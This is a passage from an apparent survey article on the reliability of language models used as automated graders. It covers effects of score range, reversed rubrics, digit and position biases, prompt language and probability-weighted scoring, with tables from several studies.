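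| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 85.2 | 19.4% |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 82.0 | 87.2 | 11.3% |
| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 13.8% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 85.4 | 24.0% |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 94.9 | 82.3 | 89.1 | 14.6% |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 94.5 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 16.1% |

The Arena-Hard average falls from 97.4 on the 0–5 range to 89.9 on 0.74–1.48, and is slightly lower still on 0.3–0.7. The same two ranges lower the MATH-500 average by about a point. Across the twelve alternatives to 0–5, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20.

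The average can stay almost the same while many individual scores change. On IFEval, using the range from −2.35 to 7.85 changed the average by 0.1 points but moved 28.8% of the scores by more than 10 points. On Arena-Hard, by contrast, switching from 0–5 to 0–100 lowered the average by 4.1 points, although only 6.6% of the scores moved by more than 10 points. Those scores can account for at most about half of the drop. The rest must come from smaller changes that the disagreement rate doesn't count, such as a 5 out of 5 becoming a 95 out of 100.

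### How much could be noise

The study never scored the same answers twice on the same range, so it didn't measure how much scores vary between identical runs. Kim and colleagues state that every judge ran at temperature 0, but according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, requests to GPT-5-mini that set a temperature return an error. GPT-5-mini, the main judge, therefore probably ran at its default temperature, with some randomness in its scores.

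Kim and colleagues did repeat the scoring in the companion study, where GPT-5-mini gave the same score again in 64% to 83% of cases, depending on the benchmark. One step on those scales is at least 11 normalised points, so every changed score would have counted as a disagreement. By that standard, noise alone could produce disagreement rates of 17% to 36%, higher than the 14.2% in the main experiment.

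The comparison is probably too pessimistic, because the judges in the companion study had to write an explanation before each score. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts under eight sets of instructions, and repeated each set unchanged. Between identical runs, 18% to 21% of the outcomes changed when the judge explained its verdict first, and 2% to 7% changed when it gave only the verdict. Kim and colleagues required only a number, although GPT-5-mini still does some reasoning before it answers.

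As in the experiment with letter grades, the lowest rate of disagreement in the table, here 9.6%, is a rough upper limit on the noise. The 24.0% for 0.74–1.48 is well above it, but for 0–10, 0–50, 0–100 and 0–1000, nearly all the disagreement on single answers could be noise. The lower Arena-Hard averages on those four ranges are harder to attribute to noise, because random errors mostly cancel over 500 answers. Yorke found that repeating GPT-4.1's default set-up moved the overall score by only about a point, even though a fifth of the individual outcomes changed.

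The closest thing to a repeat is a second set of averages in the appendix, from GPT-5-mini grading its own answers on 0–5. The Arena-Hard average is 96.4, close to the original 97.4, but the MATH-500 average is 97.8, compared with 86.5 in the main experiment. The MATH-500 gap is larger than the effect of any range in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain it. GPT-5-mini may have written new answers, or the judge may have had different reference answers. Either way, small differences between ranges on MATH-500 deserve little weight.

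### Why a 7.0 can cost 20 points

To find out which feature of a range matters, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on twelve more ranges, this time with 0–100 as the reference. Widening the range helped a little. With the lower end fixed at 0.74, raising the upper end from 1.48 to 15.74 reduced the average disagreement from 16.0% to 9.6%. Moving both ends of another range by 0.2 had a far larger effect:

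| Range | Commonest score | Share of answers given it | Its normalised value | Disagreement with 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 4.0 | 77.0% | 100 | 15.9% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 3.33 to 4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9% | 100 | 12.4% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |

On the 0–5 range, GPT-5-mini gave most answers a 5, which normalises to 100. On 6.2–7.2 it most often stopped at 7.0:

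$$\frac{7.0 - 6.2}{7.2 - 6.2} \times 100 = 80$$

An answer that would have received full marks on 0–5 therefore loses 20 points, although 7.0 is only 0.2 below the maximum. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn found in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) that language models tend to favour particular numbers whatever text they are grading. How much this distorts the scores depends on where the favoured number falls in the range.

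Uneven end points are harmless when the judge uses the exact maximum or a number very close to it. On the 1.3–2.04 range, many of the scores other than 2.04 were 2.0, which still normalises to 95.

The 10-point threshold exaggerates some of the contrasts between ranges. A judge that rounds down to 4.0 on 3.33–4.07 loses 9.5 points, which doesn't count as a disagreement, but rounding down to 1.4 on 0.74–1.48 loses 10.8 points and does count. A 4.6 on 3.7–4.7 is exactly 10 points below full marks and shouldn't count, but ordinary computer arithmetic puts it slightly below 90, so it crosses the threshold. The software seems to have counted these cases: on 6.2–7.2, 57.7% of scores differed by "more than 20" points, almost the same as the share of 7.0s, which are exactly 20 points below full marks.

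### Arithmetic or a changed judgement

Comparing 6.0–7.0 with 6.2–7.2 gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement comes from the conversion. The two ranges are equally wide, and the judge favours 7.0 on both. With each benchmark weighted by its number of answers, the disagreement is about 17% on 6.0–7.0 and 83% on 6.2–7.2.

Answers that scored 7.0 make up 58.5% of the total, so they can explain at most about 70% of the disagreement on the 6.2–7.2 range. Another 17 or so percentage points match the disagreement on the 6.0–7.0 range, where 7.0 is the maximum, and must come from noise or a real change in how the judge rated the answer. The remaining 8 or so points probably come from other scores just below the maximum.

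This division assumes that a score of 7.0 represents full marks, but the prompt gives 7.2 as the maximum, so 7.0 could instead represent slightly less than full marks. Kim and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt that help distinguish these cases. One was a list of the permitted scores, from 6.2 to 7.2 in steps of 0.1. The other was an instruction to give the maximum to a "fully correct, perfect answer", the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and intermediate scores to partially correct ones. The table shows the results for 6.2–7.2, again with 0–5 as the reference.

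| Benchmark | Disagreement, original prompt | With list of scores | With maximum-score instruction | Share given 7.2 with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 95.4% |
| AIME | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% | 70.0% |
| GPQA | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% | 65.7% |
| IFEval | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% | 37.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% | 24.2% |

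For maths, almost all the disagreement between ranges disappears when the prompt states what the maximum score is for. The judge's assessment of the answers was nearly the same on every range, and only the number it used for full marks differed.

The results on Arena-Hard are less clear. Even with the instruction, the judge gave 7.2 to only a quarter of the answers, although its average on 0–5 was 97.4. Few replies to an open-ended request are perfect. A judge using whole numbers may round an excellent reply up to 5 out of 5, then give the same reply 7.0 or 7.1 when the range leads it to use decimals. In that case, its assessment is the same on both ranges, but the 0–5 score doesn't reflect the small flaws it found.

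The maximum-score instruction reduced disagreement in all 18 combinations of six benchmarks and three ranges. On 0.74–1.48, it cut the rate from 28.8% to 14.1% for Arena-Hard, but only from 36.4% to 30.6% for IFEval. The instruction is only one sentence long, so it is worth including, but it has been tested only with GPT-5-mini and only on these unusual ranges. It might also change scores on 0–5 itself, which has not been tested. Anyone who can choose the range can avoid most of the problem by ending it on a number that the judge would naturally use for full marks.

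### Checkable answers and matters of judgement

To compare kinds of task, Kim and colleagues added two benchmarks of open-ended requests, WildBench and WritingBench. They divided the resulting eight benchmarks into four with checkable answers and four whose grading depends more on the judge's discretion.

| Benchmark | Group | Average disagreement over twelve ranges | Disagreement on 0.74–1.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
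| MATH-500 | Checkable | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Checkable | 11.8% | 19.4% |
| GPQA | Checkable | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| AIME | Checkable | 14.6% | 23.3% |
| Arena-Hard | Judgement | 9.9% | 28.8% |
| WritingBench | Judgement | 20.7% | 42.7% |
| WildBench | Judgement | 23.1% | 41.4% |
| IFEval | Judgement | 26.0% | 36.4% |

The average is 19.9% for the judgement group and 11.8% for the checkable group. Arena-Hard is an exception, with a lower average than three of the four checkable benchmarks. GPT-5-mini gave its own Arena-Hard answers nearly full marks on most ranges, which left little room for disagreement. It didn't do this on the two narrowest main ranges, 0.3–0.7 and 0.74–1.48, and there Arena-Hard had a higher rate than every checkable benchmark.

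The grouping is open to question. IFEval has the highest rate in the judgement group, yet a short program can check many of its constraints, such as a word limit. Moving it to the other group would change the averages to 17.9% and 14.6%, and the shares of answers that moved by more than 20 points would be almost equal, at 5.9% and 5.6%.

Noise may also explain part of the gap. On IFEval, even the range that agreed most often with 0–5 differed from it on 20.0% of answers, perhaps because the judge counts words unreliably. Subtracting each benchmark's lowest disagreement rate, as a rough allowance for noise, leaves about 8% for the original judgement group and 6% for the checkable group.

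Another possible cause of the stability is the reference answer, which the judge received whenever one was available. The maths and science questions have known solutions, while creative writing requests usually don't. Testing the judge on maths without reference answers would show whether the stability comes from the task or from the reference answers.

### Seventeen judges on one pair of ranges

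To compare judges, Kim and colleagues had all seventeen grade GPT-5-mini's 568 answers to AIME and GPQA on only two ranges, 0–5 and 0.74–1.48. These questions have known answers, so the researchers could also measure how well each judge separates right from wrong. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

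| Judge | Moved by more than 10 points | Moved by more than 20 points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 4.9% | 0.934 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 14.1% | 0.841 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.7% | 2.5% | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0% | 17.8% | 0.841 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.7% | 3.3% | 0.913 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.1% | 10.2% | 0.916 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.6% | 45.1% | 0.879 |
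| Gemma-3-4B | 88.0% | 86.1% | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 84.0% | 0.888 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 92.6% | 0.696 |

Larger models usually gave steadier scores than smaller ones from the same family, with clear exceptions. In the Qwen3 family, disagreement rose with size, from 15.7% at 8 billion parameters to 19.5% at 14 billion and 21.0% at 32 billion. Llama-3.1-70B changed 94.0% of its scores, far more than Qwen3-8B, which is about a ninth of its size.

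Reasoning before answering may matter more than size. Kim and colleagues gave the Qwen3, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and MiniMax judges extra room to reason before answering, and all but GPT-OSS-20B stayed at or below 21%. The Llama and Gemma judges, which did not get this extra room, were the least stable. Giving one model the same task with and without reasoning would test this.

A judge can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and still use an unfamiliar range badly. Gemma-3-4B makes this distinction almost as well as Gemma-3-27B, but its scores moved by an average of 53.7 points between the two ranges, and Llama-3.1-8B's moved by 56.5. Stopping slightly short of the maximum is unlikely to explain shifts that large. These models may have treated 0.74–1.48 as if it were 0–1. A score of 0.9 is excellent on 0–1 but normalises to only 22 out of 100 on 0.74–1.48.

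Which judge is steadiest depends on how large a change must be to count. Qwen3.7-Plus changed the fewest scores by more than 10 points, but all of those changed by more than 20. Most of the changes by GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-mini were between 10 and 20 points, as expected if they often gave 1.4 instead of 1.48.

GPT-5.4's 12.7% may be mostly noise, because in the companion study by Kim and colleagues it changed between 11% and 27% of its scores even when the prompt stayed the same. All the answers here are checkable, so the comparison can't establish which judge would be steadiest on essays or chatbot replies, where the choice of range seems to matter more.

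### The language of the grading prompt

Kim and colleagues translated the grading prompt into Korean, Chinese and Japanese and had GPT-5-mini use it to grade answers written in English. Each row compares the twelve other ranges with 0–5 in the same language.

| Language of the prompt | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.5% | 12.0% | 10.2% | 26.3% |
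| Korean | 10.6% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| Chinese | 4.2% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 33.5% |
| Japanese | 2.1% | 15.3% | 13.8% | 34.2% |

Outside maths, all three translations made the scores more sensitive to the range. Much of the increase comes from the two narrowest ranges. On Arena-Hard, the disagreement rate with the Chinese prompt was 58.4% on 0.3–0.7 and 63.8% on 0.74–1.48, compared with 23.4% and 28.8% in English. The average rate over the other ten ranges rose only from 6.7% to 8.9%.

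How often the judge gave the maximum score explains part of this. Across the four benchmarks in the table, 33.9% of answers got the maximum of 1.48 with the English prompt, compared with 21.9% with the Korean prompt and 14.3% with the Chinese one. With the Japanese prompt, however, 38.7% of answers got the maximum, more than with the English one, and scores on the 0.74–1.48 range were still less stable for code, Arena-Hard and IFEval.

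The language of the answers seems to matter less. With an English grading prompt, the rates for answers in Korean were 13.0% on LiveCodeBench, 9.3% on Arena-Hard and 29.9% on IFEval, all fairly close to those for answers in English. However, these were different answers, so they may have differed in content as well as language.

### Other models' answers and the order of the scores

GPT-5-mini graded its own answers in the main experiment, but the results are probably not limited to self-grading. In a further test, GPT-5-mini graded answers from eight models, including itself, on six ranges. On Arena-Hard, switching from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 lowered its own average by 7.2 points and the averages of the other seven models by 6.8 to 12.3 points. The main experiment may therefore have understated the effect on weaker answers.

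The eight models finished in the same order on every range, on both Arena-Hard and MATH-500. So a leaderboard that uses one range throughout may produce the same ranking even if that range is unusual. But these models were easy to rank, with Arena-Hard averages from 42.3 to 96.4 on the 0–5 range, and models only a point apart might change places.

Comparing averages from different ranges is riskier. GPT-OSS-120B had a normalised average of 91.1 on the 0–5 range, and GPT-5-mini had 89.2 on the 0.74–1.48 range. These two averages would make GPT-OSS-120B look better, although GPT-5-mini came first on all six ranges.

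The range can also affect how well a judge ranks individual texts, at least when the judge is small. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters rate the coherence of news summaries on a five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings for the largest judge in each family.

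| Judge | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

Renumbering the steps wouldn't change these correlations if the judges adjusted their scores to match. But on 2–6, Llama-3.1-8B gave most summaries a 4, the middle of the range, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 favoured a 2, the lowest score. Kim and colleagues had no human scores to compare with, so their results can't show whether judges agree best with people on 0–5, as *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* found.

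## Reversed scales and preferred numbers

Renumbering a scale may have affected Fujinuma's judges because they are biased towards particular digits. The Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters gave 2 the highest probability on both the 0–4 range, where it is the middle score, and the 2–6 range, where it is the lowest. If they had adjusted to the range, the most probable score would have moved from 2 on 0–4 to 4 on 2–6.

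Other possible reasons are that judges associate high numbers with good texts regardless of the rubric's instructions, that they favour options in certain positions in the rubric, and that the software loses information by keeping only the most likely score.

### Turning the scale upside down

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim and colleagues reversed the meaning of the numbers. Seven judges graded the same texts with a rubric in which 5 means excellent and again with one in which 1 means excellent. The criteria stayed the same. To compare the two sets of scores, the researchers converted the reversed ones back:

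$$\tilde{s} = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s$$

Subtracting a score on a reversed 1-to-5 scale from 6 converts it to the normal scale. A judge that gives a summary a 4 with the normal rubric should give it a 2 with the reversed one, which converts back to 4. If it answers 4 again, the converted score is 2 and the two scores disagree. A 3 converts to itself, so a judge that ignored the reversal would still look consistent on every text it scored 3.

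Each judge also scored the texts a third time, again with the normal rubric, to give a repeat baseline. The deficit is the agreement lost beyond that baseline:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

Here $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the repeat baseline, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share of scores that stay the same after reversal and conversion. These are the results for six of the judges on the news summaries of SummEval (small mismatches come from rounding):

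| Judge | Same after reversal | Same on a repeat | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.779 | 0.806 | 0.027 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.755 | 0.796 | 0.042 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.705 | 0.782 | 0.077 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.808 | 0.977 | 0.169 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.652 | 0.901 | 0.249 |

Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 both keep about 81% of their scores when the scale is reversed. When nothing changes, Gemma reproduces nearly 98% of its scores and GPT-5.4 only 86%, so the reversal lowers Gemma's agreement four times as much. Gemma ranks second of the seven judges for robustness before this baseline is subtracted and sixth afterwards.

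The subtraction slightly favours noisy judges, because their baseline agreement is lower and they have less to lose when the scale is reversed. Dividing each deficit by the judge's baseline roughly corrects for this. The results are 17.3% for Gemma and 4.9% for GPT-5.4, so the contrast remains.

Across the seven judges and five benchmarks, the deficit exceeded 0.02 in 30 of 35 combinations and was zero in one. The 0.02 threshold marks an effect large enough to matter in practice and isn't a significance test. In 25 of the 30 cases, the 95% interval was also above zero. The largest deficit, 0.333, was for Gemma on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale.

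A reversed rubric might also reduce agreement by making a judge more erratic. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini score a set of summaries twice with each rubric. It reproduced 90.2% of its normal scores and 86.6% of its reversed ones, but only 65.0% matched across the two rubrics. That is 25.2 percentage points below the normal rubric's repeat agreement, and using the average of the two rubrics' repeat agreement as the baseline only reduces the gap to 23.4 points. Yorke made the same kind of correction when comparing sets of instructions for a judge, subtracting the average disagreement between repeated runs of each set.

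A larger model isn't necessarily better at following a reversed scale. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters had a larger deficit than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks. Detailed descriptions of the scale don't solve the problem either. The SummEval prompt names only the two ends of the scale, while BiGGen Bench describes all five levels, but GPT-4o-mini still had a deficit of 0.242 on BiGGen Bench.

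The size of the deficit also depends on the criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit for consistency (whether the summary's claims match the article) and their largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges follow a rubric more faithfully when they can check a text against something, but some results don't fit this. GPT-5.4's largest deficit was for consistency, and on BiGGen Bench, safety was the second most affected ability even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

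Reversing the scale changed the rankings of whole systems much less than it changed single scores. On SummEval, every judge ranked the systems that wrote the summaries differently after the reversal, but for six of the seven judges, Kendall's tau fell by at most 0.03 more than it did on a repeat. GPT-4o-mini was again the exception, with an extra drop of 0.085.

These deficits measure how strongly the usual convention that high numbers are good interferes with following the instructions when the two conflict. They don't measure how wrong a judge is on an ordinary scale, where the rubric and the convention agree. They are directly relevant to scales on which a low number is good, such as German school marks or ratings of how serious an error is.

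### Averaging both directions

Kim and colleagues also averaged each judge's normal score with its converted reversed score. The average agreed better with human ratings than a single normal score did in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, raising Kendall's tau by 0.003 to 0.040. On the three benchmarks that use the judge's scores to pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations and fell in two.

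Averaging two scores reduces noise and breaks ties even without a reversal. A fairer comparison in the appendix therefore averages two scores in every case, using four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks. Averaging one normal and one reversed score was clearly better than averaging two normal scores in four of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, and clearly worse in two. It was never clearly better than averaging two reversed scores.

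For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer, the mixed average was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two normal scores but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed ones. Two reversed scores were about 2.65 points better than two normal ones, so the gain in this case seems to come from the reversed scale itself rather than from opposite errors cancelling out. The appendix does not explain why a reversed scale would work better. For anyone able to make two calls per text, it is worth comparing all three options on some labelled examples before choosing one.

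### Asking a judge for random numbers

A preference for certain digits should also appear when there is no text to grade. Asato and colleagues measured it by asking judges for random numbers, and then used the result to correct their scores. The method has five steps:

1. Write 100 versions of the request "Please generate a random integer between" the lowest and highest score, and keep the ten that the judge finds least surprising as text.
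2. For each version, read the probability that the judge gives every number on the scale, and average over the ten. Call this $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ for the number $y$.
3. Compare it with $U$, the probability that each number would have if all were equally likely.
4. When the judge grades a real text, multiply its probability for each score, $p(y)$, by a correction, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

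$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p(y)\left(\frac{U}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

5. Take the average of the possible scores, weighted by the corrected probabilities.

The exponent $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The researchers chose it from values between 0.1 and 1 using texts with human scores, so the method needs some labelled data.

Suppose a judge on a scale from 1 to 5 gives a text a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, for an average of 4.6. When asked for random numbers, the same judge picks 5 in 40% of cases and 4 in 10%, although each should come up in 20%. At full strength, the correction halves the probability of a 5 and doubles that of a 4. After rescaling to add up to 100%, the probabilities are 27% for a 5 and 73% for a 4, and the average falls to 4.27.

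The five judges tended to pick different numbers. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically for grading, tended to pick the highest numbers. Gemma-2-9B tended to pick numbers at both ends of the scale, while Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B tended to pick 1. These tendencies changed with the range, and also when the researchers put the grading instructions before the request for a random number.

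The next table shows the Spearman correlation with human scores, averaged over the five judges. The last column shows results for an older method that measures a judge's habits by giving it an empty input such as "N/A".

| Task | No correction | Random numbers | Random numbers after the grading instructions | Empty input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |
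| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |

Including the grading instructions worked best on two tasks, and the empty input worked best on the other two. The large gain on sentence similarity came mostly from one judge, Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.075 to 0.470. Without Llama, the average correlation rose only from 0.755 to 0.776. The gains on summaries were spread more evenly, with four of the five judges improving.

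The correction failed on helpfulness. Four of the judges gave most answers a 3 out of 4, although human raters gave 4 most often. The judges did not favour 3 when picking random numbers, so the correction made 3 even more likely, and a preference for that number cannot explain the cluster of 3s. Asato and colleagues attribute it to the limited ability of the models, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters.

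The habits may come partly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, compared four small models before and after this training. The models rated translations on a scale from 0 to 9. Their scores varied a good deal before the training but clustered around 8 afterwards, even for language pairs whose human scores had quite different distributions.

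Sato and colleagues measured clustering with kurtosis, which is high when most scores sit in a narrow peak. It rose in all 12 comparisons on corrected grammar, but in only 15 of the 28 on translation. The training still usually made the models better judges, raising their correlation with human scores in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons. The four exceptions all involved Gemma, which usually had the strongest clustering.

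### The order of the levels

A rubric with five described levels resembles a multiple-choice question, and models answering multiple-choice questions can favour an option because of its position. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges for this by changing the order in which the rubric listed the scores, while keeping each score's description the same. They used ten orders, with every score appearing exactly twice in each position, so a judge that went only by content would pick each position 20% of the time.

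| Judge | Stories: first place | Stories: last place | Summaries: first place | Summaries: last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

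On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last level almost three times as often as the first. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias towards either. Listing the best level last would therefore tend to raise Gemma's scores and lower GPT-OSS-20B's, making the two judges seem to differ in severity.

Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. Writing the levels as running prose made the preference about 20% stronger. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, weakened it by a third, more than any other change to the prompt.

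Averaging scores over several orders worked better. Averaging over ten orders raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.083 compared with scoring ten times in the same order. The gains were mostly for judges with a strong preference. Three orders gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones.

Xu and colleagues also ranked four candidate answers or summaries per prompt. On 15% to 41% of prompts, the winner under the fixed order changed when scores were averaged over ten orders. Ties probably explain many of the changes. At temperature 0, scoring ten times in the same order gives nearly the same whole number each time, while averaging over different orders gives fractions that separate tied candidates. Position preference can't be the main reason for the changes, because GPT-OSS-120B has hardly any and its winner changed on 21% to 38% of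 prompts.

When a single prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion up or down the list significantly changed its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest change in a criterion's average was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

### The most likely score and the weighted mean

Instead of keeping only the most likely score, software can use all the probabilities to calculate a weighted mean:

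$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k\,p(k)$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability of the score $k$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all allowed scores add up to 1. Three invented answers, graded from 1 to 9, show the difference.

| Answer | Judge's probabilities | Most likely score | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for 7, 40% for 8, 10% for 9 | 7 | 7.6 |
| B | 40% for 6, 50% for 7, 10% for 8 | 7 | 6.7 |
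| C | 40% for 3, 60% for 8 | 8 | 6.0 |

C ranks best by the most likely score, with A and B tied, but by the mean A ranks best and C worst. The mean separates A from B because it includes the probability the judge assigns to less likely scores. It is less convincing for C, because the judge's probability is split between good and bad scores and the mean of 6 falls between them.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods with four judges. They measured accuracy as how often the better of two answers got the higher score, counting a tie as half. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across pointwise and pairwise judging. The table gives the pointwise accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

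| Judge | Most likely, with explanation | Mean, with explanation | Most likely, number only | Mean, number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the gain. When GPT-4o gave only a number, its most likely scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and comparing the mean scores instead gave the right answer in 72% of those. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so breaking these ties contributes about 0.17 × 0.22, or 3.7 points, of the 4-point gain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

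A longer scale doesn't reliably remove the ties. When the judges scored from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs. Rounding its weighted mean to the nearest whole number left only 3% tied, because the probabilities often favored one text even when the most likely scores were equal. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* used sampled scores and found fewer ties on a longer scale. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model tied 43% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 5 and 27% on one from 1 to 10.

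Written reasoning reduces the benefit of using the mean because it narrows the distribution of probabilities. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities averaged 10.3% of the scale when it gave only a number and 3.9% when it explained its verdict first. A judge that is undecided about an answer may write either a favourable or a critical explanation. The score then follows from that explanation, and the probabilities no longer reflect the original uncertainty.

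Asking for only a number, without an explanation, raised the accuracy of the mean score by 6.5 points on average across the four judges, but raised the accuracy of the most likely score by only 1.4. This doesn't show that reasoning is bad for judging in general, because the explanations were short and each setting had only one prompt design. The three small judges usually did better with an explanation when they chose directly between two answers. The judges were also all models from 2024 or earlier, and many newer models reason at length before they answer.

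Reading a score from token probabilities can go wrong when a model splits a two-digit number into separate tokens, as many do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, before using it to score texts from 0 to 100, and found that the first token was nearly always a single digit. Software that read only this token would have recorded an 85 as an 8. Every text would then have fallen below the minimum score for coherence, without any error message. Some probabilities may also be unavailable. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that one commercial service reveals only the 20 most likely tokens, which may leave out some of the possible scores on a long scale.

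### Explaining the effects of digits and letters

The experiments with reversed scales and reordered rubrics partly overlap. When Kim and colleagues reversed the scale on BiGGen Bench, they kept the numbers in place and swapped the descriptions, so the best level probably moved from the end of the list to the start. A judge that favors the last position would then change its scores even if it treated high and low numbers alike. GPT-OSS-120B was tested in both studies, which helps separate the effects of position and number. It showed almost no preference for any position, yet reversing the scale lowered its performance by 0.044 on BiGGen Bench and 0.077 on SummEval. At least for this judge, the link between high numbers and quality seems to have an effect of its own.

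There is good evidence that judges favour particular digits, but only for certain judges and ranges. Qwen2.5 favoured 2 on two different ranges, and Kim and colleagues' study of numerical ranges found that GPT-5-mini tended to stop at 7.0 when the maximum was 7.2. Both results are hard to explain in any other way. The helpfulness scores, however, clustered on a digit that the judges did not otherwise favour.

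These tendencies are more visible when only the most likely score is kept. Suppose a judge gives a text a 52% chance of a 5 and a 48% chance of a 4. If a change of format moves four percentage points from the 5 to the 4, the most likely score drops from 5 to 4, while the mean falls only from 4.52 to 4.48. Wang and colleagues found that taking the most likely score was the method most sensitive to the number of steps on the scale. It is not yet known whether taking the mean also reduces the effect of reversed or relabelled scales.

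Most of this is untested for letter grades. If judges gave many 4s because of a bias toward the digit itself, the cluster should disappear when the label changes to B. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, most judges produced nearly the same distribution with letters, which is evidence against digit bias as the main cause there. A bias toward a position in the list could still explain the cluster, since each level keeps its position when the labels change.

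None of these studies asked a judge for random letters, or told it that A is the worst grade and E the best. Reversing the letters might produce larger deficits than reversing the numbers did, because an A is almost always a good mark, while a 1 can be the best mark or the worst. This test would need the same repeat baseline, and a shuffled list to separate the effect of a letter's meaning from that of its position in the list.

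A weighted mean is possible with letters, but someone must first decide how many points each letter is worth. Grades such as B+ could cause the same problem as two-digit numbers. If a model writes the plus sign as a separate token, software that reads only the first token would record a B.

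## Comparing scores that come from different evaluators

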